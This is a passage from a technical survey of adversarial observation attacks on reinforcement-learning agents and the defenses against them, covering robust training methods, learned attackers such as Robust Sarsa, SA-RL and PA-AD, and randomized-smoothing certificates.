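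where $\underline{\mu}$ and $\overline{\mu}$ are the ends of the interval for the mean action, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density. If braking at 45% turned out well and the attacker can move the mean anywhere between 30% and 55%, RADIAL rates that action as if the mean were 30%.

### Training for the whole episode

SA regularization and RADIAL consider one step at a time and ignore how errors accumulate. WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, addresses this with an additional network. Yongyuan Liang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The network $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ estimates the return after action $a$ if an attacker induces the worst reachable action at every later step. Its training target is

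$$y=r+\gamma\min_{\hat{a}\in A_{adv}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',\hat{a})$$

where $A_{adv}(s')$ contains the actions that some permitted observation could produce in the next state. In practice, convex relaxation supplies an interval for this set. The interval may include actions that no permitted observation produces, which makes the target more pessimistic. Training then favors actions with a high worst-case value, and it applies SA regularization more strongly in states where the worst action would be costly.

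Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains an adversary against a frozen policy, then freezes the adversary and trains the policy on the observations it falsifies, and repeats. A car trained this way might learn to brake early because its radar is unreliable, which a penalty on the action alone doesn't teach. PA-ATLA, by Sun and colleagues, follows the same scheme with a different adversary.

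Earlier adversarial training had used much simpler gradient attacks, with poor results. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps this way, the return on Hopper without any attack fell from 3168 to 174.

Andam and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Advis, that needs neither an adversary nor another network. It reuses the episodes that PPO has already recorded and estimates what they would have been worth under attack. Each episode $\tau$ receives a weight

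$$\rho(\tau)=\prod_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{old}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

where $\pi_{old}$ is the policy that recorded the episode, and $\pi^{wc}$ is RADIAL's worst-case probability. Averaging $\rho(\tau)R(\tau)$ over the episodes, with $R(\tau)$ the return, gives an estimate of the attacked return. If an attack makes the recorded action 20% less likely at each of ten steps, the episode's weight is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. Over a thousand steps such products collapse to zero or explode, so Advis works with short stretches of an episode and with estimators that limit the variation. Training then raises the estimate, or narrows the gap between it and the clean return.

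### Robust Sarsa: a value function worth attacking

Before 2020, the usual attack on such controllers relied on a critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The attacker adjusts the false observation so that the policy picks an action with a low estimate:

$$\hat{s}\leftarrow\Pi_{B(s)}\Big(\hat{s}-\eta\,\nabla_{\hat{s}}\,Q\big(s,\pi(\hat{s})\big)\Big)$$

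where $\eta$ is the step size. The first argument stays at the true state $s$, because the action takes effect in the real world and not in the displayed one.

PPO doesn't train such a critic and only estimates $V(s)$, the value of being in a state. An attacker who searches for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat{s})$ pursues the wrong goal. For the car, that observation shows the truck half a meter closer than it is, so the car brakes harder, which is safe. The attack also failed against a Hopper trained with SA regularization, whose return was 3523 without an attack and 3666 under this one. Zhang and colleagues point out that even where a critic exists, it may be poorly trained or have obfuscated gradients of its own.

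Their alternative, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic for the attack alone. The attacker freezes the victim, runs it without interference and records each state $s_i$, action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$, with the following state $s_i'$ and action $a_i'$. The critic then learns by minimizing

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat{a}\in B(a_i)}\big(Q(s_i,\hat{a})-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

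The first sum is the standard Sarsa objective, which makes the value of each step consistent with the reward and the value of the next step. The second penalizes critics whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, where $B(a_i)$ is a small neighborhood of the recorded action and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The data include only actions the victim normally takes, so an unsmoothed critic probably has many steep slopes that come from fitting errors rather than lost return. The last stage runs the gradient attack above with the new critic.

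Smoothing the critic made the attack much stronger on the Hopper agent trained with SA regularization. The agent's return was 3643 when the attacker used a Sarsa critic without the smoothing penalty and 1403 with it. The agent had looked almost unharmed only because the unsmoothed critic gave the attacker a bad signal. The penalty doesn't always help the attacker. On an undefended Humanoid, the return was 1036 with the smoothed critic and 716 with the unsmoothed one, so an attacker has to try several values of $\lambda$.

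Robust Sarsa can also miss attacks that build up over several steps. Its critic learns from episodes without interference, so $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from one bad action followed by normal behavior. The critic therefore gives a high value to an action that looks harmless on its own but leads to failure two false readings later.

### The attacker's decision problem

SA-RL, the attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes this blind spot by training the attacker on attacked episodes. It rests on the reduction described in the opening section, in which a fixed victim becomes part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's actions are the false observations $\hat{s}$, and the transition probabilities follow from the victim's policy. The reward completes the definition:

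$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s')=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\,p(s'\mid s,a)}&\text{if }\hat{s}\in B(s)\\[10pt]C&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The fraction is the victim's expected reward over the actions that could have led from $s$ to $s'$. The constant $C$ penalizes the attacker for exceeding the budget, heavily enough that doing so never benefits it. If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, any $C$ below −100 is enough, because an attacker that stays within the budget can't receive a total lower than −100.

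An optimal attacker in this problem causes the worst case for the victim. For every attack $\nu$ within the budget and every starting state, the attacker's expected return is exactly the victim's with the sign reversed, since both collect mirrored rewards along the same path. The attack with the highest return for the attacker is therefore the one with the lowest return for the victim. Standard theory adds that, under mild conditions, some deterministic rule is optimal from every state at once. Against a victim without memory, then, an attacker gains nothing from memory or randomness. The victim's worst-case return $V^*$ satisfies

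$$V^*(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

In a small environment, a program can solve this exactly. It starts with a guess of zero for every state, then sweeps through the states repeatedly, trying every permitted observation in each one and keeping the lowest result. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, fifty sweeps reduce it to at most about 0.5% of its initial size. The term $\gamma V^*(s')$ accounts for attacks at later steps, which Robust Sarsa's critic does not.

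A robot has infinitely many states, so SA-RL approximates the optimal attack by training a second neural network with PPO. This network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker clips to the budget. On an undefended Ant, the return was 268 under the strongest Robust Sarsa attack and −872 under SA-RL. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained attacker, because the guarantee holds only for the exact solution.

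Their own results show that a trained SA-RL attacker can fall well short of the optimal one. They tested seven agents on each of four robots, with 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per agent. Robust Sarsa still did more damage to five of the 28 agents. For example, a HalfCheetah trained with ATLA scored 2170 under Robust Sarsa and 2709 under SA-RL. An optimal attacker would have lowered the score to 2170 or less, so the SA-RL search had failed to find one. Four of the five agents had trained with ATLA, perhaps because they had already met attackers like SA-RL's.

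### PA-AD: learning which action to induce

SA-RL has to choose one number for every number in the observation. The Ant's observation has 111 of them, while eight joint torques drive the robot. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), the attack by Sun and colleagues, therefore searches among actions. A trained network called the director picks the action $\hat{a}$ that the victim should take. A gradient step then looks for the observation that comes closest to producing it:

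$$\hat{s}=\arg\min_{\bar{s}\in B(s)}\big\|\pi(\bar{s})-\hat{a}\big\|^2$$

For the car, the director might choose 10% braking, and the gradient step would look for the radar reading within half a meter that brings the policy's output closest to 10%. If the gradient step can only reach 30%, the director adjusts its choices based on the results of 30% braking. Like an SA-RL attacker, it learns from the negative of the victim's reward.

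| Attack | What the attacker learns | Gradient through the victim | Plans for continued attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | The value of each action | Needed | No |
| SA-RL | The perturbation | Not needed | Yes |
| PA-AD | The action to induce | Needed | Yes |

PA-AD searches a smaller space than SA-RL, but it depends on a useful gradient, and an attacker has to adapt the gradient step for policies smoothed with random noise. Either attack could be stronger on a given robot, which is a reason to run both.

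### Thousands of attackers per agent

Since learned attackers are so sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, Andam and colleagues checked whether the same settings work best against every defense. They trained six defended agents and attacked each with PA-AD in 432 different settings. For every agent they took the 5% of settings that left the lowest return, about 22, and compared these sets across agents with the Jaccard similarity:

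$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity is 1 if two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Two sets of 22 settings with two in common would have a similarity of 2/42, or about 0.05. The measured overlap was low. The strongest settings against one defense are often ineffective against another, so an evaluator who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on the next will probably overestimate the second agent's robustness.

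In their main evaluation, Andam and colleagues therefore tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. These came from 776 distinct settings, each run with three random seeds. They ran every attack for 1,000 episodes and computed the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the returns. Attacking the six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or nearly a year on a single processor, excluding the computation used to train and select the agents.

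With so many attackers, the choice of summary matters. In one comparison of five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks, both the mean and the median ranked first an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers, ahead of one that never did. A mean over attackers also depends on how many weak ones the tester includes. A thousand useless attackers would raise it and leave the minimum unchanged. Since a real attacker can choose the best attack available, the minimum is the natural measure. Andam and colleagues supplement it with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the $n$ attackers:

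$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\lceil\alpha n\rceil}\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil\alpha n\rceil}R_{(i)}$$

where $R_{(1)}$ is the return under the strongest attacker, $R_{(2)}$ under the next strongest, and so on. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 2,328 attackers, it averages the worst 24 results, which makes it less sensitive to a single lucky attacker.

The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of the attackers. SA-ATLA is the original ATLA with SA-RL as its adversary. The budgets are 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

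| Defense | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularization | 4903 → 3796 | 3555 → 1129 | 6129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4054 → 4028 | 3487 → 859 | 3114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5401 → 343 | 3261 → 869 | 6132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4294 → 1934 | 3106 → 615 | 5781 → 1624 |
| WocaR | 5666 → −89 | 3317 → 596 | 6403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4781 → 4111 | 2600 → 1569 | 4627 → 2155 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR had the highest clean return, 5666, and the lowest return under attack, −88.8. RADIAL lost less than 1% on HalfCheetah but three quarters of its return on Hopper, so a defense that holds on one robot may fail on another. Andam and colleagues do not list an undefended agent, but in 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues at the same attack budgets, undefended agents fell to −660 on HalfCheetah, 636 on Hopper and 1086 on Walker2d. The comparison is rough because the simulator and the training have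 changed. Measured against those undefended returns, the attackers broke WocaR on Hopper and Walker2d, and they broke SA regularization on Walker2d but only partially on the other two robots. Advis kept a clear benefit on all three.

Using any one of the three attacks alone would have overstated the robustness of some agents. Robust Sarsa, the oldest, did the most damage in ten of the eighteen cells, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD supplied more than half of the attackers. In the most striking case, PA-ATLA on Walker2d, the lowest return was 4701 under SA-RL and 3737 under PA-AD, which would have looked like a successful defense, but Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1624. In theory the best possible SA-RL attacker does at least as much damage as any Robust Sarsa attacker, so all 600 SA-RL attackers fell far short of the best possible one. Training against an adversary that plans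 ahead seems to have made the agent hard for such adversaries to learn to attack, while a critic-based attack still worked.

### How much the large test establishes

Andam and colleagues developed Advis themselves, and several choices may have favored it. They selected the final settings of every defense by its performance against the same attackers that produced the reported scores, so all the scores probably overstate performance against new attackers. Advis also had more to tune, with three loss functions, none of which was best on every robot.

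Andam and colleagues tested weaker versions of ATLA than its inventors, Zhang and colleagues, recommended. They tested each idea separately, so their ATLA agents had neither SA regularization nor a recurrent memory, and they trained every agent for two million steps. Zhang and colleagues had trained ATLA on these robots for five million steps and got their best results by combining it with both. On HalfCheetah, the combination scored 4806 under their strongest attack, compared with 2170 for ATLA alone. The score of 343 in the table is for ATLA alone, so it isn't evidence against the combination.

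Advis earned less than most other defenses on Hopper and Walker2d when nobody was attacking. On Walker2d, SA regularization had the better CVaR once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.02, so which defense is better depends on how much weight a user gives to the very worst attacks. Returns on Walker2d also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1463 around Advis's lowest score and 2097 around SA regularization's. Larger attack budgets reduced Advis's advantage. When the budget on Walker2d doubled to 0.1, Advis's return under Robust Sarsa fell from 3190 to 910. On Hopper at 0.1, Advis scored 1116 and SA regularization 1079.

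More fundamentally, 2,328 attackers from three fixed families are a weaker test than one attack designed for a particular defense. Andam and colleagues tuned the attacks separately for each agent, but none of the attacks exploits how that agent was trained. Against WocaR, an attacker with full access could use the defense's own worst-case network, which already estimates the most harmful reachable action, to choose targets for PA-AD's gradient step. It is unknown whether this would beat Robust Sarsa, but the 2018 and 2020 studies of classifiers built this kind of attack by hand.

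Certificates would make some of this searching unnecessary, but they rarely bound the return. Convex relaxation can prove that a robot's action stays within an interval, but the return still depends on how the body reacts over hundreds of steps. Games with few actions are easier to certify. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong player whose every action in the test episodes provably stayed the same when each pixel changed by up to 1/255, so no attack within that limit could change its score from those starting positions. If $n$ steps lack such a proof and each allows $m$ actions, a verifier has to follow up to $m^n$ possible games, which is 59,049 for ten steps with three actions each.

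### Automating the search

Tramèr and colleagues doubted in 2020 that anyone could automate adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses they examined, and they concluded that each attack needs to be carefully tailored to its target. The evaluation by Andam and colleagues supports that conclusion, but it also suggests that a program could do some of the tailoring, since much of it consisted of trying combinations from a list.

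Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, built such a program for world-model agents. An agent of this kind learns to predict how its environment will develop, using a compact internal code, and chooses its actions from that code. The main victim was DreamerV3, trained on 26 Atari games and 20 control tasks. The attacker alters the camera images, and the program searches for the best configuration, meaning an attack family, a budget, the number of steps and restarts, and a rule for dividing the effort over an episode. The five families include APGD-CE and Square, which also appear in the AutoAttack suite for classifiers. The program rates each configuration by

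$$U=D+0.25\,F-0.15\log(1+T)-0.05\,V,\qquad D=\frac{J_{clean}-J_{adv}}{|J_{clean}|+1}$$

Here $J_{clean}$ and $J_{adv}$ are the average returns without and with the attack, $F$ is the share of actions that change, $T$ is the running time, and $V$ measures how much the return varies under attack. If the return in Pong falls from 21 to −21, the drop $D$ is about 1.9.

The search begins by running the victim without an attack and summarizing its internal states, predictions, actions and rewards as a vector. The program looks up similar victims in a memory of past attacks and starts from the configurations that worked on them. A small language model then proposes changes based on the results so far. The program screens the proposals over a few episodes and retests the most promising ones over more.

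On Atari, WMAttack caused an average drop of 1.034, compared with 0.446 for random search and 0.497 for an adapted version of Claudini, an automated research system that looks for attacks on language models. On the control tasks, the drops were 0.682, 0.352 and 0.319, in the same order. WMAttack beat both alternatives on 24 of the 26 games and 18 of the 20 control tasks. It also took longer, at about 106 minutes on Atari compared with 77 for the Claudini version, and roughly twice as long as either alternative on the control tasks.

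Private Eye, where the drop was 7.146, inflates the Atari average. Without that game, the averages are about 0.79 for WMAttack and 0.42 for the Claudini version. The improvement is still large, but part of it may come from larger perturbations, because the program can choose the perturbation budget and $U$ does not penalize larger budgets. Many of the winning Atari configurations used budgets of 20 or more brightness levels out of 255, and one used 26. A comparison at a fixed budget would show how much the search contributes.

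Tests with parts of the system removed also gave mixed results. In these tests, the final drop on Atari was 0.665 with both the memory and the refinement, 0.615 with neither, and only 0.349 with refinement alone. A good starting point thus seems essential to the refinement, but the two together added little to the simplest version. Larger language models did not reliably help either, as a Qwen model with three billion parameters found stronger attacks than one with seven billion. On one game, Freeway, the chosen attack changed 52% of the agent's actions but did not reduce its return.

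None of the victims had a defense, so these results do not settle the disagreement with Tramèr and colleagues. They doubted that designing a new attack after studying a new defense could be automated, whereas WMAttack automates the choice among existing attacks and their settings. Guo and colleagues cite Claudini as evidence that automated systems can discover strong attacks on language models. A direct test on robot controllers would give such a system the code of a defense like WocaR or Advis, let it write its own attack objectives, and compare the result with the three fixed families at the same budget.

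## Agents smoothed with random noise

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an observation before a neural network processes it. It became a standard defense for image classifiers in 2019, when Jeremy Cohen and colleagues derived a certificate for it that requires no knowledge of the network's weights. For agents, it can provide a proven lower bound on the return of a whole episode, which the trained robot controllers lack. But the noise interferes with the attacker's gradients, so a weak attack can make a smoothed agent look more robust than it is.

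### Acting on one draw or on many

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a single noisy copy of each observation. At every step the agent draws fresh noise $\delta_t$, adds it to the observation $o_t$ and acts on the result:

$$\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)=\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\delta_t),\qquad \delta_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Some agents run the network on many noisy copies of the same observation and combine the results. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyzes both an agent that acts on one noisy copy and an agent that averages the estimated value of each action over many copies. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) introduced S-DQN, a game player in which each noisy copy votes for an action, and S-PPO, a robot controller that takes the median of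 each motor command across the copies.

The right attack depends on which kind of agent it faces. Suppose the car brakes whenever $s+\delta>0$, where $s$ is a rescaled reading that is higher when braking is more urgent, and $\delta$ is standard normal noise. For any one draw, a slight change in $s$ almost never changes the decision, so the gradient is zero. The chance of braking, however, changes smoothly:

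$$P(\text{brake})=P(\delta>-s)=\Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attacker who lowers the reading from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of braking from 84% to 69%. If the car has to brake at five steps in a row, with independent noise at each, the attack cuts the chance that it brakes at all five from about 42% to 16%.

EOT can find this slope, but not by averaging the gradients of the decision itself, since they are all zero. The attacker can replace the decision with a smooth score, such as the estimated value of braking, and average the gradients of the score. Gaussian noise also allows an estimate that uses only the outputs:

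$$\nabla_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s+\delta)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,f(s+\delta)\big]$$

If $f=1$ when the car brakes and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side at $s=1$ is about 0.24, the slope of $\Phi$ at that point.

The same shift has almost no effect on a car that takes a majority vote over many draws. At a reading of 0.5, 69% of the draws still produce a vote to brake. With five draws, the shift lowers the chance of a majority for braking from 97% to 83%, but with 101 draws the chance stays above 99.9%. To change the vote reliably, the attacker has to push the reading below 0. An attack on a single-draw agent should therefore reduce the chance of the right action at every step where that action matters. An attack on a voting agent should concentrate on the steps where it can change the majority.

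### What the certificates guarantee

Kumar and colleagues give the attacker a budget $B$ for the whole episode, measured as the Euclidean length of all the perturbations together. If the smoothed agent reaches a return of at least $R_0$ with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within the budget

$$P(\text{return}\ge R_0)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

An agent that wins 95% of its games, for example, still wins at least 74% when $B=\sigma$.

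Kumar and colleagues prove that the certified bound for classifiers also holds for agents. This needs its own proof because an agent's action can reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use that to choose the next perturbation. They also construct a one-step game in which the bound is exact. The braking car example is such a game if the car earns its reward by braking once. At a reading of 1, the car brakes with probability 84%. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can't push that probability below $\Phi(1-0.5)$, or 69%, and the attack above reaches that floor.

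For agents that combine many draws, the certificate starts with single actions. If the two most popular actions receive shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the votes, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

can change the winner. For the voting car at a reading of 1, the shares are 84% and 16% and the radius is 1, exactly the distance to the point where the vote changes. In practice the agent has to estimate the shares from a limited number of draws, which makes the certified radius smaller.

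In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues use average values in place of vote shares and rescale them with an estimate of the lowest and highest values the network can produce. The algorithm clips every value to the estimated range before averaging, so the radius is valid for an agent that acts on the clipped values. Sun, Gao and Weng object that the true range may be wider than the estimate, which would make the radius too large, but this objection does not apply to such an agent. A wide range still weakens the certificate. In an example they give, the radius shrinks from 0.086 to 0.007 when the range grows from 7 to 20.

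Wu and colleagues compute a lower bound on the return by searching through the game. Starting from the first state, their program follows every action that an attack within the budget might cause and records the lowest return on any path. This works only in a deterministic game, and the number of states to explore can become very large.

A valid floor can also be used to check attack results. If an attack within the budget seems to push the return below the floor, the cause is sampling error or a mistake in the proof, the code or the budget. When Wu and colleagues attacked their agents with PGD, the return never fell below the floor, and for some agents it equalled the floor over a wide range of budgets. In those cases, no attack within the budget could be stronger than PGD. Other agents had equal returns under PGD but very different floors, a difference that the PGD results alone did not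 reveal.

The certified floors get weaker as episodes get longer. Kumar and colleagues found that in a version of Pong that ends after one goal, typically about 100 steps, the floor was higher than the score of an undefended agent under an actual attack. This was not true in the full game, which ends when one player has 21 goals. The bound must hold even for games in which one perturbation spoils all later rewards, whereas a lost rally in Pong has little effect on the next. The budget an attacker needs to lower the average score grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate does not.

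### Averaging over 128 draws

Kumar and colleagues also built an adaptive attack on their own defense. At each step, it uses PGD to search for observations that make the agent take an action whose estimated value is well below that of the best action. It picks the most harmful action it can induce. If it can't induce any such action, it leaves the observation unchanged and saves the budget for later. Against smoothed agents, the attack averages every value and gradient over 128 noise draws. It also accounts for the noise that the agent actually drew for earlier frames still in the agent's memory.

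The smoothed agents did far better under this attack than the certificate guarantees. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guaranteed minimum was too low or the attack too weak. The attack may be weak, they suggest, because it changes which action has the highest average value, but the agent acts on a single draw of the noise, where a different action may have the highest value.

The braking car shows how much this mismatch can weaken an attack. Suppose the estimated advantage of braking equals the noisy reading. The average advantage is then $s$, and the attack by Kumar and colleagues succeeds only if it can lower the reading to 0. It can't do this with a budget of 0.5 per step, so it leaves the reading at 1, and the car keeps its 42% chance of braking five times in a row. An attack that lowers the probability of braking would cut this chance to 16%. Even with a larger budget,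 their attack stops once it reaches the boundary, where half of the noise draws still lead to braking.

But the guaranteed minimum can also be too low. Five shifts of 0.5 have a total length of about 1.12, and for a clean success rate of 42% the bound then guarantees only about 9%, although no attack limited to 0.5 per step can push the car's success rate below 16%. Even a perfect attack would therefore leave a gap between the measured result and the bound. In Pong, nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the bound, so the test of policy smoothing is inconclusive.

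### Noise-aware attacks on S-DQN

Adding noise can ruin the play of a network that was not trained with it. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ lowered an ordinary deep Q-network's score from 21.0 to −20.8 without any attack. S-DQN therefore places a denoiser in front of an existing network and trains the denoiser to restore the clean image and preserve the network's action values. Sun, Gao and Weng report that earlier smoothed agents did much worse than theirs, but the comparison is not quite fair. They added noise to the earlier agents only after training, whereas Kumar and colleagues had trained with noise, and Wu and colleagues had recommended a smaller $\sigma$ for Pong, from 0.01 to 0.03.

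Sun, Gao and Weng noticed that ordinary PGD did little damage to smoothed game players, and designed S-PGD for them. With $D$ for the denoiser, $Q$ for the value network and $a^*$ for the action that wins the vote, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\Delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\log\frac{\exp Q\big(D(s+\delta+\Delta),a^*\big)}{\sum_a\exp Q\big(D(s+\delta+\Delta),a\big)}$$

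The fraction is a smooth approximation of the share of votes that $a^*$ receives. S-PGD draws one new noise sample $\delta$ at every gradient step, so each gradient is a rough estimate of the average, but the errors partly cancel over successive steps. S-PA-AD uses the same objective in PA-AD, the learned attack that chooses which action to induce.

The table gives S-DQN's average return over five episodes, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel.

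| Game | No attack | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PGD reduced the return by 23.6% on average and S-PGD by 61.8%, with Pong's return measured from its lowest score of −21. On Freeway, a tester who used only PGD would have concluded that the agent was almost unaffected. The return on Pong hardly changed under any attack, and the differences are within the variation between episodes.

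Accounting for the noise made less difference to PA-AD, whose average reduction rose from 48.1% to 55.4%. This is probably because PA-AD's director trains on the returns of the real, noisy agent and so learns which choices work despite the noise. PA-AD was still weaker than S-PGD on Freeway, so its search had not found the best attack there.

S-PGD reduced S-DQN's score to 0 on RoadRunner, where an undefended agent also scores 0 at this budget, and came close on Freeway, but the defense held on Pong. At a budget of 0.01, S-DQN still scored 33.0 on Freeway and 23,320 on RoadRunner under S-PGD, while PGD reduced the undefended agent to 0 on both, so smoothing raised the budget an attacker needs. Stronger noise raised it further. Increasing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.15 raised the return on Freeway under S-PGD at a budget of 0.05 from 6.6 to 20.2, but lowered the clean return from 34.0 to 26.4.

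Smoothing also worked better when combined with robust training. S-DQN with a value network trained by RADIAL scored 32.0 on Freeway and 13,020 on RoadRunner under S-PGD at the 0.05 budget. Without smoothing, the RADIAL network scored 21.0 on Freeway and 620 on RoadRunner under PGD.

### Smoothed robot controllers

For S-PPO, Sun, Gao and Weng found no clear difference between ordinary and noise-aware attacks. They compared four attacks on two robots, Walker and Hopper. In six of the eight cases, the noise-aware version left the agent with a slightly higher return. Under PA-AD, for example, switching to the noise-aware version raised the return from 1077 to 1224 on Walker and lowered it from 1190 to 1114 on Hopper. One possible explanation is that these policies change little over the range of the noise, so gradients with and without it point in similar directions. Sun, Gao and Weng observe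 that PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better than deep Q-networks do.

The choice of attack mattered much more, and in two cases SA-RL missed much stronger attacks. On Humanoid, S-PPO earned 6956 without an attack and 6785 under SA-RL, but only 265 under PA-AD, close to the undefended agent's 153. On Walker, a smoothed agent trained with an ATLA-style adversary earned 5010 under SA-RL, more than its return of 4897 without an attack, but only 2170 under Robust Sarsa.

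The best result came from combining S-PPO with SA regularization. On Walker, this agent's return was 4566 without an attack and at least 4026 under all four attacks, while the return with SA regularization alone fell to 718 in the same tests. A larger search for attacks might still lower the combined agent's return, since Andam and colleagues trained thousands of attackers and substantially reduced the returns of other agents on this robot.

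### Between the strongest attack and the floor

The certificates for S-DQN cover much smaller perturbations than the attacks use. On Freeway, for example, the certified floor is a return of 28 when the perturbation at each step has a Euclidean length of at most 0.005. The attacks may change every pixel by 0.05. On a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, the usual size for Atari agents, such a change can have a length of

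$$0.05\times\sqrt{84\times 84}=4.2$$

or 840 times the certified limit. The fall to 6.6 is therefore compatible with the floor of 28. Sun, Gao and Weng give no floor for any budget above 0.005.

The floor and the attack results also apply to different agents. Sun, Gao and Weng estimated the floors by running episodes with one noisy copy per observation, so the floors apply to an agent that acts on a single noisy copy. The attacks targeted the agent that votes, so an attack within the certified budget could push that agent below 28 without contradicting the theorem.

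On RoadRunner, the sample is too small to support the largest certified budgets. The episodes have 2,500 steps, so a budget of 0.005 per step adds up to $0.005\sqrt{2500}=0.25$, which is five times the noise level of 0.05. The floor under the median return is then the score that the agent falls below, without an attack, in a fraction $\Phi(-5)$ of episodes, or about three in ten million. Sun, Gao and Weng estimated it from 1,000 episodes, too few to show how low returns fall in such rare episodes. Their figure of 18,001 is probably close to the lowest return in the sample and is not a proven floor. The sampling rule that Wu and colleagues use would reject the RoadRunner floors from a budget of 0.003 upwards.

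Attacks on smoothed agents seem to have advanced little since 2024. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) benchmark Gaussian noise as a defense, but they compute each attack on the undefended policy and add the noise afterwards, so the test is oblivious. Even so, the noise didn't help on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and it lowered the score under all three attacks for the two agents that had learned to land well. The benchmark averages return over several budgets and expresses it as a fraction of the clean result. For one of these agents, the noise lowered this figure from 0.590 to 0.556 under PGD.

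*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) computes a smoothing certificate from 500 noise draws at each of 1,500 states. The certificate shows how large a perturbation must be before it can change an agent's action. A separate test strengthens the PGD attack by running it from five random starting points and keeping the worst success rate. Restarts help when a search starts from a poor point, but an attack on a smoothed agent must also account for the noise. If the agent acts on a single noise draw, a learned adversary could do this by training on the agent's noisy returns.

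## Noisy, mixed and switching policies

A defender can also randomize the policy itself, by adding noise to the network's weights or by keeping several policies and choosing among them. The attacker then cannot be sure which network will receive the false observation. The protection depends on what the attacker can learn about the choice, and how soon.

### Two policies and three perturbations

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass 100 pillars, with one decision and at most one point for each. One policy passes every pillar on the left and another passes every pillar on the right, and each returns 100 without an attack. An attacker has three perturbations. Perturbation A makes the pillar appear farther to the right than it is, so a robot passing on the left clips it and earns nothing, while a robot passing on the right swings wide and still earns its point. Perturbation B does the reverse.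 Perturbation C falsifies the robot's speed reading, so the robot slows down on either side and earns only 0.4 points per pillar.

An attacker who knows that the robot always goes left uses A and reduces the return to 0. If the robot instead picks the left-hand policy with probability $p$ and keeps the draw secret, its expected return under the best attack is

$$\min\{100(1-p),\;100p,\;40\}$$

With an even mixture, A and B each leave the robot with 50 on average, so the attacker chooses C and the robot earns 40. Any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same result. Mixing raises the worst case from 0 to 40 but no further, because C harms both policies.

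*MTDeep* (2017) proposed secret draws of this kind for image classifiers, with a new draw for every image. An agent makes many decisions, so its designer must also choose how often to draw.

| When the robot draws a policy | What the attacker sees before choosing a perturbation | Return under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Once per episode | Nothing | 40 |
| Once per episode | Earlier decisions | 0.4 |
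| At every pillar | Earlier decisions | 40 |
| At every pillar | The current draw | 0 |

When the robot draws a policy once per episode, the attacker can identify it from the robot's first move. The attacker uses C at the first pillar, sees which side the robot takes, and uses the matching perturbation at the other 99. If the robot draws again at every pillar, its earlier decisions don't help the attacker predict the next one.

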